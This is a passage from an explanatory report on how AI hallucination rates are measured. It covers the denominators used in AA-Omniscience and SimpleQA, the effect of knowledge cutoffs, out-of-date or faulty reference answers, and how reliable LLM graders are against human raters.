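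The hallucination rate is of most practical use in systems that can search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit these systems, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer instead of guessing. Suppose that every response in the table above that was neither right nor wrong had led to a successful search. Haiku would have searched on 62 questions out of 100 and ended with 78 right and 22 wrong. GPT-5 would have searched on 12 and ended with 51 right and 49 wrong. Haiku would go from far behind GPT-5 to far ahead in correct answers. Under this assumption, the hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model couldn't answer correctly by itself on which it guessed instead of searching. In practice, some searches fail, and 62 searches cost more than 12.

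A model in such a system still needs knowledge to decide what to search for. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, short for Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting models to other software. A model that expands the abbreviation to "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

### Why the rate can rise when a model improves

The same denominator has a serious weakness, because learning more correct answers can raise a model's hallucination rate even if it gives no more wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 / 50, or 20 per cent. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it skipped, it gets 70 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 20, and its rate rises to 10 / 30, or 33 per cent.

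Turning an abstention into a right answer raises this rate, unless the model makes no errors. Turning an error into a right answer lowers it, unless the model never abstains. New knowledge can therefore raise or lower the rate, depending on which questions it covers.

As accuracy rises, the rate is also based on fewer questions, and these are the hardest ones for that model. Models with different accuracies are therefore, in effect, measured on different questions. If a model gets 80 per cent right, its rate is based on the hardest fifth of the questions, while the rate for a model that gets 40 per cent right is based on more than half of them.

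Faulty questions also distort the hallucination rate more as accuracy rises. Suppose that 1 per cent of a test's reference answers are wrong and that a model always gives the true answer to those questions. The grader will mark all of these answers as errors. They make up about 1 per cent of the non-correct responses at an accuracy of 16 per cent, and nearly 5 per cent at an accuracy of 79 per cent. A model that gave the true answer to every question would have a measured accuracy of 99 per cent and a hallucination rate of 100 per cent.

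### The standing in December 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for the current version of the test, has Claude Fable 5.2 in first place in December 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answered wrongly, 12 per cent. Since 21 per cent of its responses were not correct, its hallucination rate is 12 / 21, or about 57 per cent. (Rounding in the published figures means that it could be anywhere from 51 to 63.)

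Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, at its medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, it answers more questions correctly, guesses more often, or both. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58 per cent, a hallucination rate of 11 per cent and a net score of 54 at that setting. For Claude Opus 5.5, the previous leader, it reports a hallucination rate of 50 per cent and a net score of 48.

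Accuracy at the medium setting has to be estimated. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes Carbon's rate as the lowest among models that answer at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. In the table, accuracy at the medium setting is assumed to lie between 45 per cent and the high setting's 58 per cent.

| Version 1.1, per cent | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) |
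|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79 | 65 | 58 | 45–58 |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 57 | 50 | 11 | 4 |
| Error rate over all questions | 12 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 13 | 21 | 7 | 3–5 |
| Net score (L = 1) | 67 | 48 | 54 | 43–56 |

Carbon has a lower error rate than Fable by any of the three denominators. Even compared with Carbon (high), Fable's rate is about five times as high over non-correct responses, two to three times as high over all questions, and less than twice as high over attempted answers. But Fable gives 21 more right answers per 100 questions, so it scores higher than Carbon (high) as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 2.8. At a penalty of 9, Fable would score about −29 and Carbon about 17, so someone who needs answers that are almost always right would choose Carbon.

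The two Claude models illustrate the weakness of the published rate. Fable, the newer model, has a higher rate than Opus 5.5, even though it gave fewer wrong answers and more right ones. When Fable attempted an answer, it was wrong 13 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for Opus 5.5. A user who wanted to avoid false answers to questions like these would therefore have reason to prefer Fable, despite its higher published rate.

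News coverage of Carbon repeated the previous year's confusion, this time with a favourable number. Voss wrote that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time" on factual questions. That rate covers only responses that were not correct, and multiplying it by their share of all responses gives about 2 per cent of all questions. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same mistake gives 91 per cent instead of 42. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but at the high setting it was second to Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, whose rate Artificial Analysis put at 4 per cent.

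LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third on Artificial Analysis's December list, with a hallucination rate of 8 per cent. Two slightly smaller models from the same series got only 6 and 7 per cent of the questions right on the original version of the test. If LFM3-1.7B did about as well, it would have given about as many wrong answers as right ones and abstained on most of the other questions. About half of its answers would be wrong, despite its low hallucination rate.

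### A right answer that lowers the total

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one ranking of models. AA-Omniscience counts for 15 of the index's 100 points, with up to 10 for accuracy, up to 5 for the "non-hallucination rate" (100 per cent minus the hallucination rate) and none for the net score.

This formula also has the weakness described above. Fable 5.2 gets 7.9 points for its accuracy of 79 per cent and about 2.14 for its non-hallucination rate of 43 per cent, for a total of 10.04. If it correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise to 80 per cent, for 8 points. But its hallucination rate would rise to 12 / 20, or 60 per cent, so it would get only 2 points for non-hallucination, and its total would fall to 10.00.

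The effect is tiny, but the formula penalises a right answer. This happens whenever the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of responses that are not correct, as it is for Fable (57 per cent against 21 per cent). It doesn't happen for Opus 5.5 or Carbon, whose accuracy is lower. It will happen for more models as accuracy improves, unless they also abstain more. A program that never answered would earn 5 of the 15 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half right.

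### Why the two versions do not compare

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. Version 1.1 also uses a different grader from the one in the 2025 paper. Artificial Analysis says the scores are not directly comparable with those of version 1.

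The differences look small on average. Net scores fell by 2 points, with a median fall of 0.6, which suggests that a few models dropped a lot and most hardly moved. But a reader can't convert one version into the other by subtracting a point or two. For Gemini 4 Argon, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the results on version 1, and the results on version 1.1 come from the company's article on Carbon four weeks later:

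| Gemini 4 Argon (high), per cent | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 | 48 |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 15 | 4 |
| Error rate over all questions | 8 | 2 |
| Net score (L = 1) | 42 | 46 |

Argon's hallucination rate fell by almost three quarters, and its net score rose while most models' scores fell. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, going from 51 to 50 per cent. Removing easy questions can't explain Argon's result, because the hallucination rate excludes questions a model gets right. The corrected questions are a more likely cause, because a model's rate depends most on faulty reference answers when it makes very few real errors. The new questions, the new grader or a change to Argon itself could also have contributed, and the published figures don't separate these causes.

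Results also shifted within version 1. In November 2025, GPT-5 (high) and Grok 4 each had an accuracy of 39 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro had 53 per cent. On the March 2026 leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, the first two had 41 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro had 56 per cent. These increases are larger than repeated runs would normally produce. Because the models come from three different companies, a change in the questions or the grading is a likelier explanation than three separate improvements.

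The 91 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and the 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon are therefore not directly comparable, because they come from different versions of the test. Some of the improvement is surely real, since Argon scored 15 per cent on the old version. But it is unknown how much of the remaining drop, from 15 to 4 per cent, comes from better models and how much from the change in the test.

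### Public and private questions

Developers could raise their scores by training on the test, so Jackson and colleagues kept 90 per cent of the original questions private. They published the other 600, chosen to match the full set in topics and model results. They consider these enough for an overall result but too few for results in a single field.

Artificial Analysis released a new public set with version 1.1 and adjusted it so that accuracy, hallucination rates and overall results would be consistent with those on the private questions. Across 86 models, it reports a correlation of 0.991 between the public and private net scores, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average.

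This is good evidence that outsiders can use the public questions to estimate a model's overall result, but little evidence that developers haven't trained on them. The comparison dates from the launch of the new version, before any developer had time to train a model on the new public questions, and the company had selected those questions to agree with the private ones. The correlation is also less impressive than it sounds, because the models range from very weak to very strong. Two sets of questions can rank such a mixed group almost identically and still differ by several points for an individual model. The check will be more useful as a baseline. If a later model scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, there will be good reason to suspect that it was trained on the public set.

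## Knowledge cutoffs and questions a model could not have learned to answer

A model that finished training in 2024 can't have learned who won an election in 2025. If a closed-book test includes that question, the model has to guess or abstain, so its hallucination rate depends partly on when its developer collected the training data.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. These dates vary widely, even within one company. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page from September 2026, lists a cutoff of June 2026 for that model and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company was still selling.

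Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives July 2025 as the end of the smaller model's training data and February 2025 as its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive. Training data cover the last months before a cutoff thinly because people keep writing about an event for years. Data that end in July 2025 contain years of articles about the events of 2020, but only the first reports about those of June 2025.

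*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) shows this thinning in a large collection of facts extracted from GPT-4.1, whose stated cutoff is 1 June 2024. The collection has 232 deaths dated 2024, and their number drops steeply over the year, with fewer than 20 in June and the following months.

*Dated Data* (2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a given source as the date at which its knowledge of that source actually ends. For example, a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 might know only the 2022 tax code. The gap arises partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old text, and partly because developers fail to remove all the near-duplicates of older pages.

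A model's knowledge tends to decline gradually around its effective cutoff rather than stop at a single date. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asks 200 financial questions about each month and fits a curve to the model's accuracy, with a high plateau, a decline and a low plateau. The cutoff also depends on the kind of fact. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) found that its performance on news questions dropped in February 2023 and again that September. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model did no better than chance on monthly financial figures from after mid-2021.

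Stated cutoff dates can also be too early. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may know about events up to a few months after that date, and its release date is a safer limit on what it could know.

### Two models with different cutoffs

Abstaining is normally the best response to a closed-book question about an event after the model's cutoff. Some answers are easy to guess, such as the winner of a tennis match between two named players, but most are not.

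In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, two models each know 60 per cent of what they could have learned. Each attempts half of the questions it doesn't know and gets them all wrong. All 1,000 questions fall before the newer model's cutoff, but 200 fall after the older model's. The first two columns of figures show the results. The last two show what happens if the older model treats the 200 later questions differently.

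| | Newer model | Older model, answers half of the later questions | Older model, answers a tenth of them | Older model, answers all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Wrong | 200 | 260 | 180 | 360 |
| Abstained | 200 | 260 | 340 | 160 |
| Error rate over all questions | 20% | 26% | 18% | 36% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 25% | 35% | 27% | 43% |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 50% | 50% | 35% | 69% |

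In the first comparison, the older model looks worse by two of the three rates, although it learned the same share of what was available to it and is no more likely to guess when it doesn't know an answer. The rate over non-correct responses is the same for both models if, as assumed here, the older model guesses as often about events after its cutoff as about other things it doesn't know. That rate then equals the guessing frequency, however many questions about those events the test contains.

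The assumption fails if the older model detects that a question is about a time after its cutoff. If it then answers only a tenth of the later questions, its hallucination rate over non-correct responses falls to 35 per cent, and its rate over all questions is lower than the newer model's, although the newer model still gives 120 more correct answers. The assumption also fails if the older model overestimates its cutoff date and answers every question.

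### What models do after their cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They instructed the models to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, was used to score each response from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. They then used an algorithm to look for the dates at which the scores dropped.

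| Model | Detected cutoff | Abstained before, per cent | Abstained after, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | December 2024 | 28.7, rising to 46.8 from February 2023 | 95.1 |
| Grok-4 | Late 2024 | 6.5 | 77.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2023 | 5.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | January 2024 | 0.4 | 12.6 |

All four models abstained more often on questions from after the cutoff, but by very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted about 5 per cent of these questions, so it can't have answered more than about 5 per cent of them wrongly. gpt-oss-120b had an average score of 0.19 after its cutoff, so at most 19 per cent of its responses scored anything. Another 32 per cent were abstentions, so at least 49 per cent were wrong answers. Adding recent questions to a test would therefore hardly raise Claude Sonnet 4's error rate over all questions, but could raise gpt-oss-120b's a great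 deal.

These figures don't show whether models are less likely to guess about events after their cutoff than about other facts they don't know. The figures are shares of all questions, and a model has more reason to abstain on questions about those events because it knows fewer of the answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives the counts needed to check this for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The numbers of wrong answers and the three rates are recomputed.

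| Qwen3-1.7B | Before the cutoff (296 questions) | After the cutoff (488 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 140 | 95 |
| Wrong | 156 | 246 |
| Abstained | 0 | 147 |
| Error rate over all questions | 53% | 50% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 53% | 72% |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 100% | 63% |

On questions from after the cutoff, a much larger share of the answers the model gave were false. However, it gave false answers to about the same share of all questions, and the share of its non-correct responses that were false answers fell by more than a third. A tester who added recent questions could therefore report that the model hallucinates more, about as much, or less, depending on which rate they used.

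Kazei's test includes 153 obscure questions about older facts, which helps explain the fall. The model got two thirds of these wrong and never abstained. It seems to have reacted to the date rather than to its own uncertainty, since nearly every later question contains a year. The effect may differ in size on other tests, because 330 of the 488 later questions came from files written to elicit refusals. Qwen3-1.7B also graded its own answers, although a second grader with web search mostly agreed with it.

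A model that relies on dates needs an accurate estimate of its own cutoff, and many models lack one. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it gave a date about a year too early. Qian and colleagues studied the same problem with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rates. The models had to choose a value and label it as known or guessed.

For the period after each model's knowledge ended, GPT-5 reported guessing on all the facts used to measure knowledge, GPT-4o on 97 per cent, and Llama-3.3-70B on only 78 per cent. Llama's responses continued to indicate knowledge of facts up to early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. A model like this is most likely to state falsehoods confidently about the period between the actual end of its knowledge and the later end date its responses imply.

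GPT-5 made the opposite mistake about earlier facts. It said it didn't know 46 per cent of them, but it picked the right value for three quarters of those when it wasn't allowed to answer "I don't know". Random guessing would have got about 27 per cent right. If it had abstained on all of those questions in an ordinary test, it would have lost many right answers.

### How recent the questions are

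SimpleQA mostly avoids the problem of cutoffs, because its questions had to be answerable by the end of 2023 and have answers that don't change. Every current model has a later cutoff. Some models in the original 2024 results may have missed a few questions because their stated cutoffs were earlier, August 2023 for Claude 3 Haiku and October 2023 for GPT-4o. The rule also means that SimpleQA can't measure how often a model makes things up about the past three years.

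AA-Omniscience favours recent facts. Jackson and colleagues take questions from the latest versions of their sources and estimate each question's "first answerable date", when the information needed to answer it first became public. Some questions, such as how many arteries cross the rim of the male pelvis, have no clear date.

Jackson and colleagues accept that this disadvantages models with earlier cutoffs, but consider it "reasonable to reward recency of embedded knowledge". They say the effect is minimal because fewer than 2 per cent of the questions first became answerable in 2025.

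The argument holds for accuracy and the net score, because a model with older knowledge is less useful to someone who wants current facts. It is weaker for the hallucination rate, which is meant to measure how readily a model makes things up.

The 2 per cent figure shows that the effect is small for a model whose knowledge runs to the end of 2024. If 20 of the 1,000 questions in the example above fell after the older model's cutoff, instead of 200, its error rate over all questions would be 20.6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the newer model. But for a model like gpt-oss-120b, whose effective cutoff was September 2023, the questions from 2024 matter too. The figure also predates the questions Artificial Analysis added in October 2026, so the share from 2025 and later may have grown.

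### Reference answers that go out of date

A test can also become less accurate after its release if the correct answers change. SelfAware, a test from 2023, includes a question about the most populated country in the world and gives China as the reference answer. The grader will mark a model wrong for answering India, which is now correct, and will mark a model with an older cutoff right for still answering China.

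Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took the questions whose answers change over time from five older tests and searched the web for the current answers. By July 2025, the share of these questions with out-of-date reference answers ranged from 24 per cent in Natural Questions to 64 per cent in BoolQ. It was 37 per cent in TruthfulQA, which several of the studies described earlier used.

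Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer when the reference answer was out of date. GPT-4o-mini did so on 17 to 24 per cent of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test. The effect on a whole test is smaller, because most facts don't change. If a tenth of the questions are time-sensitive and the grader wrongly rejects a fifth of the answers to them, the error rate over all questions rises by 2 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues' estimates are rough, since human reviewers judged only about 90 per cent of the web search results to be accurate.

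Testers can reduce this problem by attaching a date to each reference answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) does this for 1,913 claims in Japanese, but only some of the models it tested as fact-checkers took a stated date into account.

A benchmark can also give credit for an answer that comes with a warning. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a response to a time-sensitive question as appropriate abstention if the model gives an approximate answer and mentions its cutoff. SimpleQA's grader would mark the same response as incorrect if it contradicted the reference answer.

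### When the grader's knowledge ends too early

Language models used as graders also have knowledge cutoffs. This matters most when a grader has no reference answer and must judge from memory whether a claim is true. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models were much worse at checking claims from after their cutoffs than at checking older ones. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that every model it tested was less accurate on news from after its cutoff, and that the models often misclassified new events.

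A grader like this penalises models for being up to date. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 5 are false and 20 are true statements about events after the grader's cutoff. If the grader catches all 5 errors but also rejects 5 of the 20 true statements, it will report an error rate of 10 per cent instead of 5. A model that wrote only about older events would not be penalised in this way.

A reference answer helps because the grader then only has to compare two texts, but the grader's outdated knowledge can still affect its judgment. Pęzik and colleagues warn that their grader might accept "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025" in reply to a question about when the boxer died, although the reference answer is 21 March 2025. Their own test put the grader's knowledge cutoff at July 2024, so the false reply would have agreed with what the grader had learned.

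Here a grading error would count a hallucination as a correct answer. Pęzik and colleagues think such errors are too rare to affect their estimates of cutoffs. A further-trained version of Mistral Small, one of the models they examined, got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. They attribute these scores to lucky guesses and grading errors.

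## SimpleQA Verified and the reliability of graders

SimpleQA's grader marks a response incorrect when it contradicts the reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, or the grader misjudges the response, a true statement counts towards the hallucination rate. Most models get so many SimpleQA questions wrong that a few such mistakes barely change their error rate, but when a model's error rate is low, these mistakes can make up much of it.

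### How many reference answers are faulty

OpenAI based its estimate that about 3 per cent of the questions are faulty on a third trainer's answers to 1,000 of them. The ChatGPT grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect, and Wei and colleagues examined those 56 by hand.

| Reason for the "incorrect" grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Real fault in the question or reference answer | 28 |
| Grader failed a right answer | 15 |
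| Trainer gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| Trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |

Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Reputable sources disagreed on the answers to others. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A few questions had two right answers, such as one about John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

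The estimate could be too low, because Wei and colleagues checked only answers the grader had marked incorrect. If all three trainers relied on the same mistaken web page, their answers would have agreed and nobody would have noticed the error.

Haas and colleagues, the Google researchers who revised the test, also found a lot of repetition. SimpleQA has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, 8 about the codes of Indian transport offices and 7 about episodes of *South Park*. They suspect that individual trainers wrote these in batches because of how OpenAI rewarded the work. A model that can't answer one of the Colombian questions probably can't answer the others either, so the 119 together measure less than 119 unrelated questions would.

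### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Google's researchers removed more than three quarters of the questions, recording Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score as they went. The table combines some of their steps.

| Step | Removed | Left | F-score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Remove questions that share a source or closely resemble another | 1,662 | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0 |
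| Balance topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 145 | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numerical answers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove easy questions | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The balancing step reduced the share of answers that are dates from 33 per cent in the original set to 22 per cent in the set that Haas and colleagues kept. The share of science and technology questions fell from 20 to 16 per cent.

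The researchers looked for conflicting sources by comparing the reference answers with the cited web pages and with answers from several models with web search. They corrected some reference answers and removed the questions they couldn't settle.

Of the 3,326 questions they discarded, the researchers removed 145 because sources conflicted. Those 145 were 12 per cent of the questions that reached this step, four times OpenAI's estimate of the share of faulty questions. The earlier steps may explain part of the difference. When the researchers had to choose between similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Good models are especially likely to all get a question wrong if its reference answer is wrong, so this preference would have kept faulty questions in the set. Google may also have applied a stricter standard than OpenAI.

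Resolving the conflicts and adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.4 points. The ranges alone raised it by 1.9 points, or about 20 answers that changed from wrong to right on the same questions. Removing questions that leading models all answered correctly then lowered the score by 2.8 points. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the final score is close to the original.

### How the models' scores moved

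Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on both versions with the same grader. The table shows eight of them. The error rates and the F-scores on the original version are recomputed from the published figures.

| Model | F-score, original | F-score, revised | Abstained, per cent (revised) | Error rate over all questions, per cent (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 | 1.1 | 43.6 |
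| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 5.4 | 43.7 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 51.9 | 0.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 | 3.0 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9 | 33.3 | 3.6 | 63.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 | 3.5 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 | 66.1 | 21.4 |

(Gemini 2.5 Pro's abstention rate of 1.1 per cent is lower than the 4 per cent inferred earlier from this F-score and the accuracy that Google DeepMind published later. The paper gives a slightly higher accuracy, 55.3 per cent instead of 54.5, so the two figures evidently come from different runs.)

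The ranking hardly changed. DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4, o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4, and the other nine models kept their places. Claude Opus 4 came seventh by F-score, although it gave the fewest wrong answers of the 13 models.

The statistically significant changes were falls for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and a rise for o4-mini. The way the questions were selected could have caused the falls, because keeping questions that a model has already failed lowers its score. GPT-4o was one of the three models whose errors decided which questions stayed, and the two Claude models are closely related to another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the pattern isn't uniform, since the scores of Google's own models, which are related to the third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, changed by less than 1.5 points.

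### Google's objection to the New York Times study

In 2026 Google publicly criticised SimpleQA's original reference answers. At the request of the New York Times, the startup Oumi had put the benchmark's questions to Google Search and checked the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. The newspaper's article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported that they were 85 per cent accurate in October 2025 and 91 per cent accurate in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Google replied that the test contained incorrect information, and in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) a company spokesperson calls it "known for being full of errors".

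Oumi answered that Gemini models' scores on the original and revised tests are within about 3 per cent of each other. This is a weak defence because Google corrected answers and made the questions harder at the same time, which can produce similar totals, as the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro show.

OpenAI's estimate gives a better idea of how much the faults could matter. If 3 per cent of the questions are faulty, and the Overviews answered all of these correctly but were marked wrong, their real error rate in February was about 6 per cent instead of 9. That would be a large correction, but most of the errors would remain. Faulty reference answers are unlikely to explain the rise in accuracy from 85 to 91 per cent, because both rounds used the same answers.

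Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools score nearly perfectly on the revised set, which gives Google's objection some support. But they used such models to decide which questions to remove, so these models should do well on the rest. Someone could settle the dispute by using independent sources to check the few hundred Overviews that Oumi's grader marked wrong.

### Hedges, ranges and extra details

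Google also rewrote the grading prompt. To find weak points in the original, Haas and colleagues used it to grade each response ten times, at a sampling setting that made the grades vary, and read the responses with the least consistent grades. One answered a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The reference answer was 200, and the response gave three per minute, or 180 per hour.

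The table shows how the two prompts treat such cases. The reference answer is Malia and Sasha in the examples about the names of Barack Obama's daughters, and 120k in the examples about numbers.

| Response | Original prompt | Google's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged but right: "Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" | Correct | Correct |
| Hedged and wrong: a child may be "named James" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
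| Several candidates: Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Range: "more than 50k" | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Near miss: "115k" | Correct | Incorrect |
| Extra name: "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Right names with a wrong birth date | Unclear | Correct |

Google designed its grading prompt so that a model can't gain by listing several guesses. The prompt gives credit only if the response settles on one answer and that answer is right. But it counts a list without a choice as an abstention, whereas an example in the original prompt counts it as an error. A model that often answers this way will therefore have a lower hallucination rate under Google's prompt.

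The original prompt required numerical answers to be right "to the last significant figure". Google instead wrote a range into each numerical reference answer. Small counts must be exact, numbers up to about 10,000 have a margin of roughly 1 per cent, and larger ones roughly 5 per cent. This usually helps the model. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. An answer of 8,333 used to be marked wrong and is now marked right. The new rule can be stricter for round numbers, as the 115k example shows.

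Google's prompt also tells the grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference answer. When asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, one model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until May 1950, a year later than the question implies. Under the new prompt, the response counts as correct whether or not that date is true. The hallucination rate does not include false details like this, and finding them requires checking each claim separately.

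### How often graders agree with people

Wei and colleagues checked their grader informally. They read 100 responses with each of the three grades and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300. Other researchers have since compared graders with people more systematically, mostly by having people grade the same responses against the same reference answers.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) checked Gemini 2.5 Flash on 400 short answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with three graduate students on questions about obscure knowledge, and *ListQA* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on list answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o as its grader. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) studied the grading of answers about statutes.

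Several of these studies report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance. If people mark 90 per cent of answers correct, a grader that marks every answer correct will agree with them 90 per cent of the time, but its kappa will be zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

| Study | Agreement with people | Kappa | Effect on the measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* | – | 0.93 and 0.97 | – |
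| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | 90–93% | 0.82–0.88 | 1.4 points too high |
| *ListQA* | 92.8% | 0.79 | About 2 points too low (GPT-5.4) |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | 86% and 90% | 0.73 and 0.81 | – |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 88.3% | – | 9.9 points too low |

Human graders do not always agree with each other either. In the UQ study, the two human annotators had a kappa of 0.95, so the grader matched each of them about as well as they matched each other. In the study of warm models, the two human graders agreed on 95.7 per cent of answers, clearly more often than GPT-4o agreed with either of them.

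The last column matters more for a hallucination rate than the percentage of agreement. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the grader disagreed with people on about 8 per cent of responses, but its mistakes mostly cancelled out, and it ranked the four models in the same order as people did. In *Beyond Case Law*, the grader disagreed with people on nearly 12 per cent of responses, and in almost all of these it failed an answer that people had accepted (10.8 per cent of all responses, compared with 0.9 per cent for the reverse). The answers it failed tended to be true but not specific enough.

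A grader may also ignore the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with false ones and told graders to mark responses by the new answers. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, no better than chance on their balanced set. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent. The graders often rejected responses that matched the false reference answer because that answer conflicted with what they had learned in training. The effect was stronger when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one. SimpleQA's obscure questions should therefore cause this mistake less often, although a grader with outdated knowledge can still make it.

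### When people check the facts instead

Most of these studies cannot detect faulty reference answers, because the human raters and the grader both rely on them. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by having annotators look up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the reference answers. The questions came from two older tests, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. A grader that marked each answer pass or fail against the reference answers failed about 20 per cent of the factually correct answers and passed about 3 per cent of the wrong ones.

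Many of these failures occurred because the reference answers were incomplete or out of date. Such failures are probably rarer on SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to have a single, unchanging answer. Still, the failures show that a grader can agree closely with people about whether an answer matches the reference and yet reject many true answers.

Feng and colleagues also built a grader that checks Wikipedia when an answer doesn't match the reference. It rejected only 8 per cent of correct answers, but accepted 7 per cent of incorrect ones.

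Grading errors can also change which system a developer chooses. In a pilot with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues compared rules for deciding how confident a model should be, and used exact text matching to grade the answers. This marked 48 of the 115 correct answers as wrong, but none of the 26 incorrect answers as right. It therefore favoured rules that gave low confidence to many correct answers. A system that answered only when its confidence was at least 80 per cent would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 under these rules than if it had used the model's own stated confidence, and only 8 more incorrect ones. The difference was much smaller when the researchers repeated the test with new questions.

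### Artificial Analysis's choice of grader

For the first version of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues compared four graders with their own manual grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on. They found that it matched the manual grading better than gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, but they do not give the figures.

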